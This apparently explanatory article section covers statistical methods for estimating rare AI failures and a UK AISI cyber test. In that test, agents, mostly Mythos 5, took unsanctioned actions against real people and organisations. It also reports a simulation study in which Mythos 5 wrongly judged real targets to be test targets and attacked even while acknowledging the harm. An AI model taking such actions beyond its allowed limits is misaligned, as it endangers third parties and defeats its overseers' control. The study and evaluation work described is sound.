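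Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and on Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion weights. Most events were the appearance of a particular word, and the rarest had a probability of about one in a billion. They chose words because they could calculate a precise reference probability from the model's own probabilities. For each ordinary output, they added up the probability at every step that the word would come next, stopping if it appeared. Each output contributes to this estimate even if the word never occurs, and the references for the longest outputs had errors below 1 per cent.

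The table shows the number of GPT-2 outputs needed for 95 per cent of the estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. The first row gives averages over ten words.

| Event | Probability | Plain sampling | Altered model | Total computing, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word within 50 tokens | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | About 950 times less |
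| Three words in a set order within 10 tokens | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times less |
| Three words in any order within 10 tokens | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times less |
| Three common words in a set order within 10 tokens | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | About 60 times more |

With only 128 outputs after training, 95 per cent of the estimates for GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. These estimates are crude, but they would be accurate enough to distinguish a daily failure from one that happens once in several years.

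The method works less well on more complicated events and larger models. Three words in any order can occur in many more ways than three in a set order, so the method reduces the number of outputs needed by less. For single words appearing within ten tokens, it needed about four times as many outputs from Gemma-2 as from GPT-2.

An agent's task may run to thousands of tokens, and long runs make the weights very uneven. If altering the model raises the average squared weight by 1 per cent per token, the average grows by a factor of only 1.6 over 50 tokens, but by about 10⁴³ over 10,000. As with a long drive, the tester would have to alter the model only at the moments that matter, and she may not know which those are. Yang and colleagues see their method as a possible way to assess agents over long tasks, but they note that there are no reliable reference probabilities for complex, realistic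 failures, so nobody can yet say how accurate the method is for, say, an agent that pays invoices.

### Ten runs out of 122

Evidence about real agents comes from much smaller tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. AISI found no resulting harm.

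| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be about 4 to 15 per cent. For Mythos 5 alone, nine out of 43 is 21 per cent, with an interval of about 10 to 36 per cent.

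The runs were not independent, however. AISI reports that the 19 actions formed a few connected groups, mostly from one sustained line of activity, and that some agents used what others had left behind. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 24 independent runs with two failures, the interval would widen to between 1 and 27 per cent.

Even a correct interval would not estimate the rate in deployment, because the testers had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse, a combination the public doesn't get. They had also misconfigured some of the prompts, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that the task was impossible within its intended limits. The overall figure of 8.2 per cent also depends on how many runs the testers gave each model. It would probably have been higher with 100 runs of Mythos 5 and 22 of the others.

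In importance-sampling terms, AISI drew its runs from a proposal distribution that makes failures frequent, but nobody knows the weights needed to convert the results into a real-world failure rate. If one real task in 1,000 resembled the test and agents failed at the same rate, such tasks would cause about 80 failures per million real tasks. If only one in a million resembled it, the figure would be 0.08. Safeguards would lower both figures by an unknown amount. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

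A safer way to learn more is to repeat the situation in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, did this and found similar behaviour in Mythos 5 and in models from other companies. But unlike brakes, an agent may behave differently if its reasoning treats the surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5's reasoning often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

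### Finding failures and claiming safety

122 runs can be enough to find failures, since a failure that occurs in one run in 40 has about a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. AISI argues that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and that this alone warrants attention. It didn't need to know how likely the behaviour was to decide on tighter internet controls and on monitoring that can block actions during a run. These measures resemble narrowing a robot's operational design domain and adding a run-time monitor, and neither requires a complete list of the agent's possible actions.

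A claim of safety needs far more evidence. If all 122 runs had been clean and independent, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 2.4 per cent. At ten million tasks a day, that rate would allow up to 240,000 failures. To show a rate under one failure in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean runs by the 3/r rule, nearly 250 times as many as AISI ran. Those runs must also resemble real use, with the usual safeguards on and the usual mix of tasks.

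Old records may supply some of the numbers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations, which is more than 30,000. Even if the scan found no failures, the transcripts would support a claim only about the models and tasks they record, and only if the scan could recognise every failure.

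A small test is more useful for checking a repair. Suppose Anthropic changed Mythos 5, and AISI repeated the 43 runs and found no unsanctioned actions. If the runs were independent and the failure rate were still 21 per cent, that result would occur by chance less than once in 20,000 tries, so the change would almost certainly have helped. The new failure rate could still be as high as 7 per cent.
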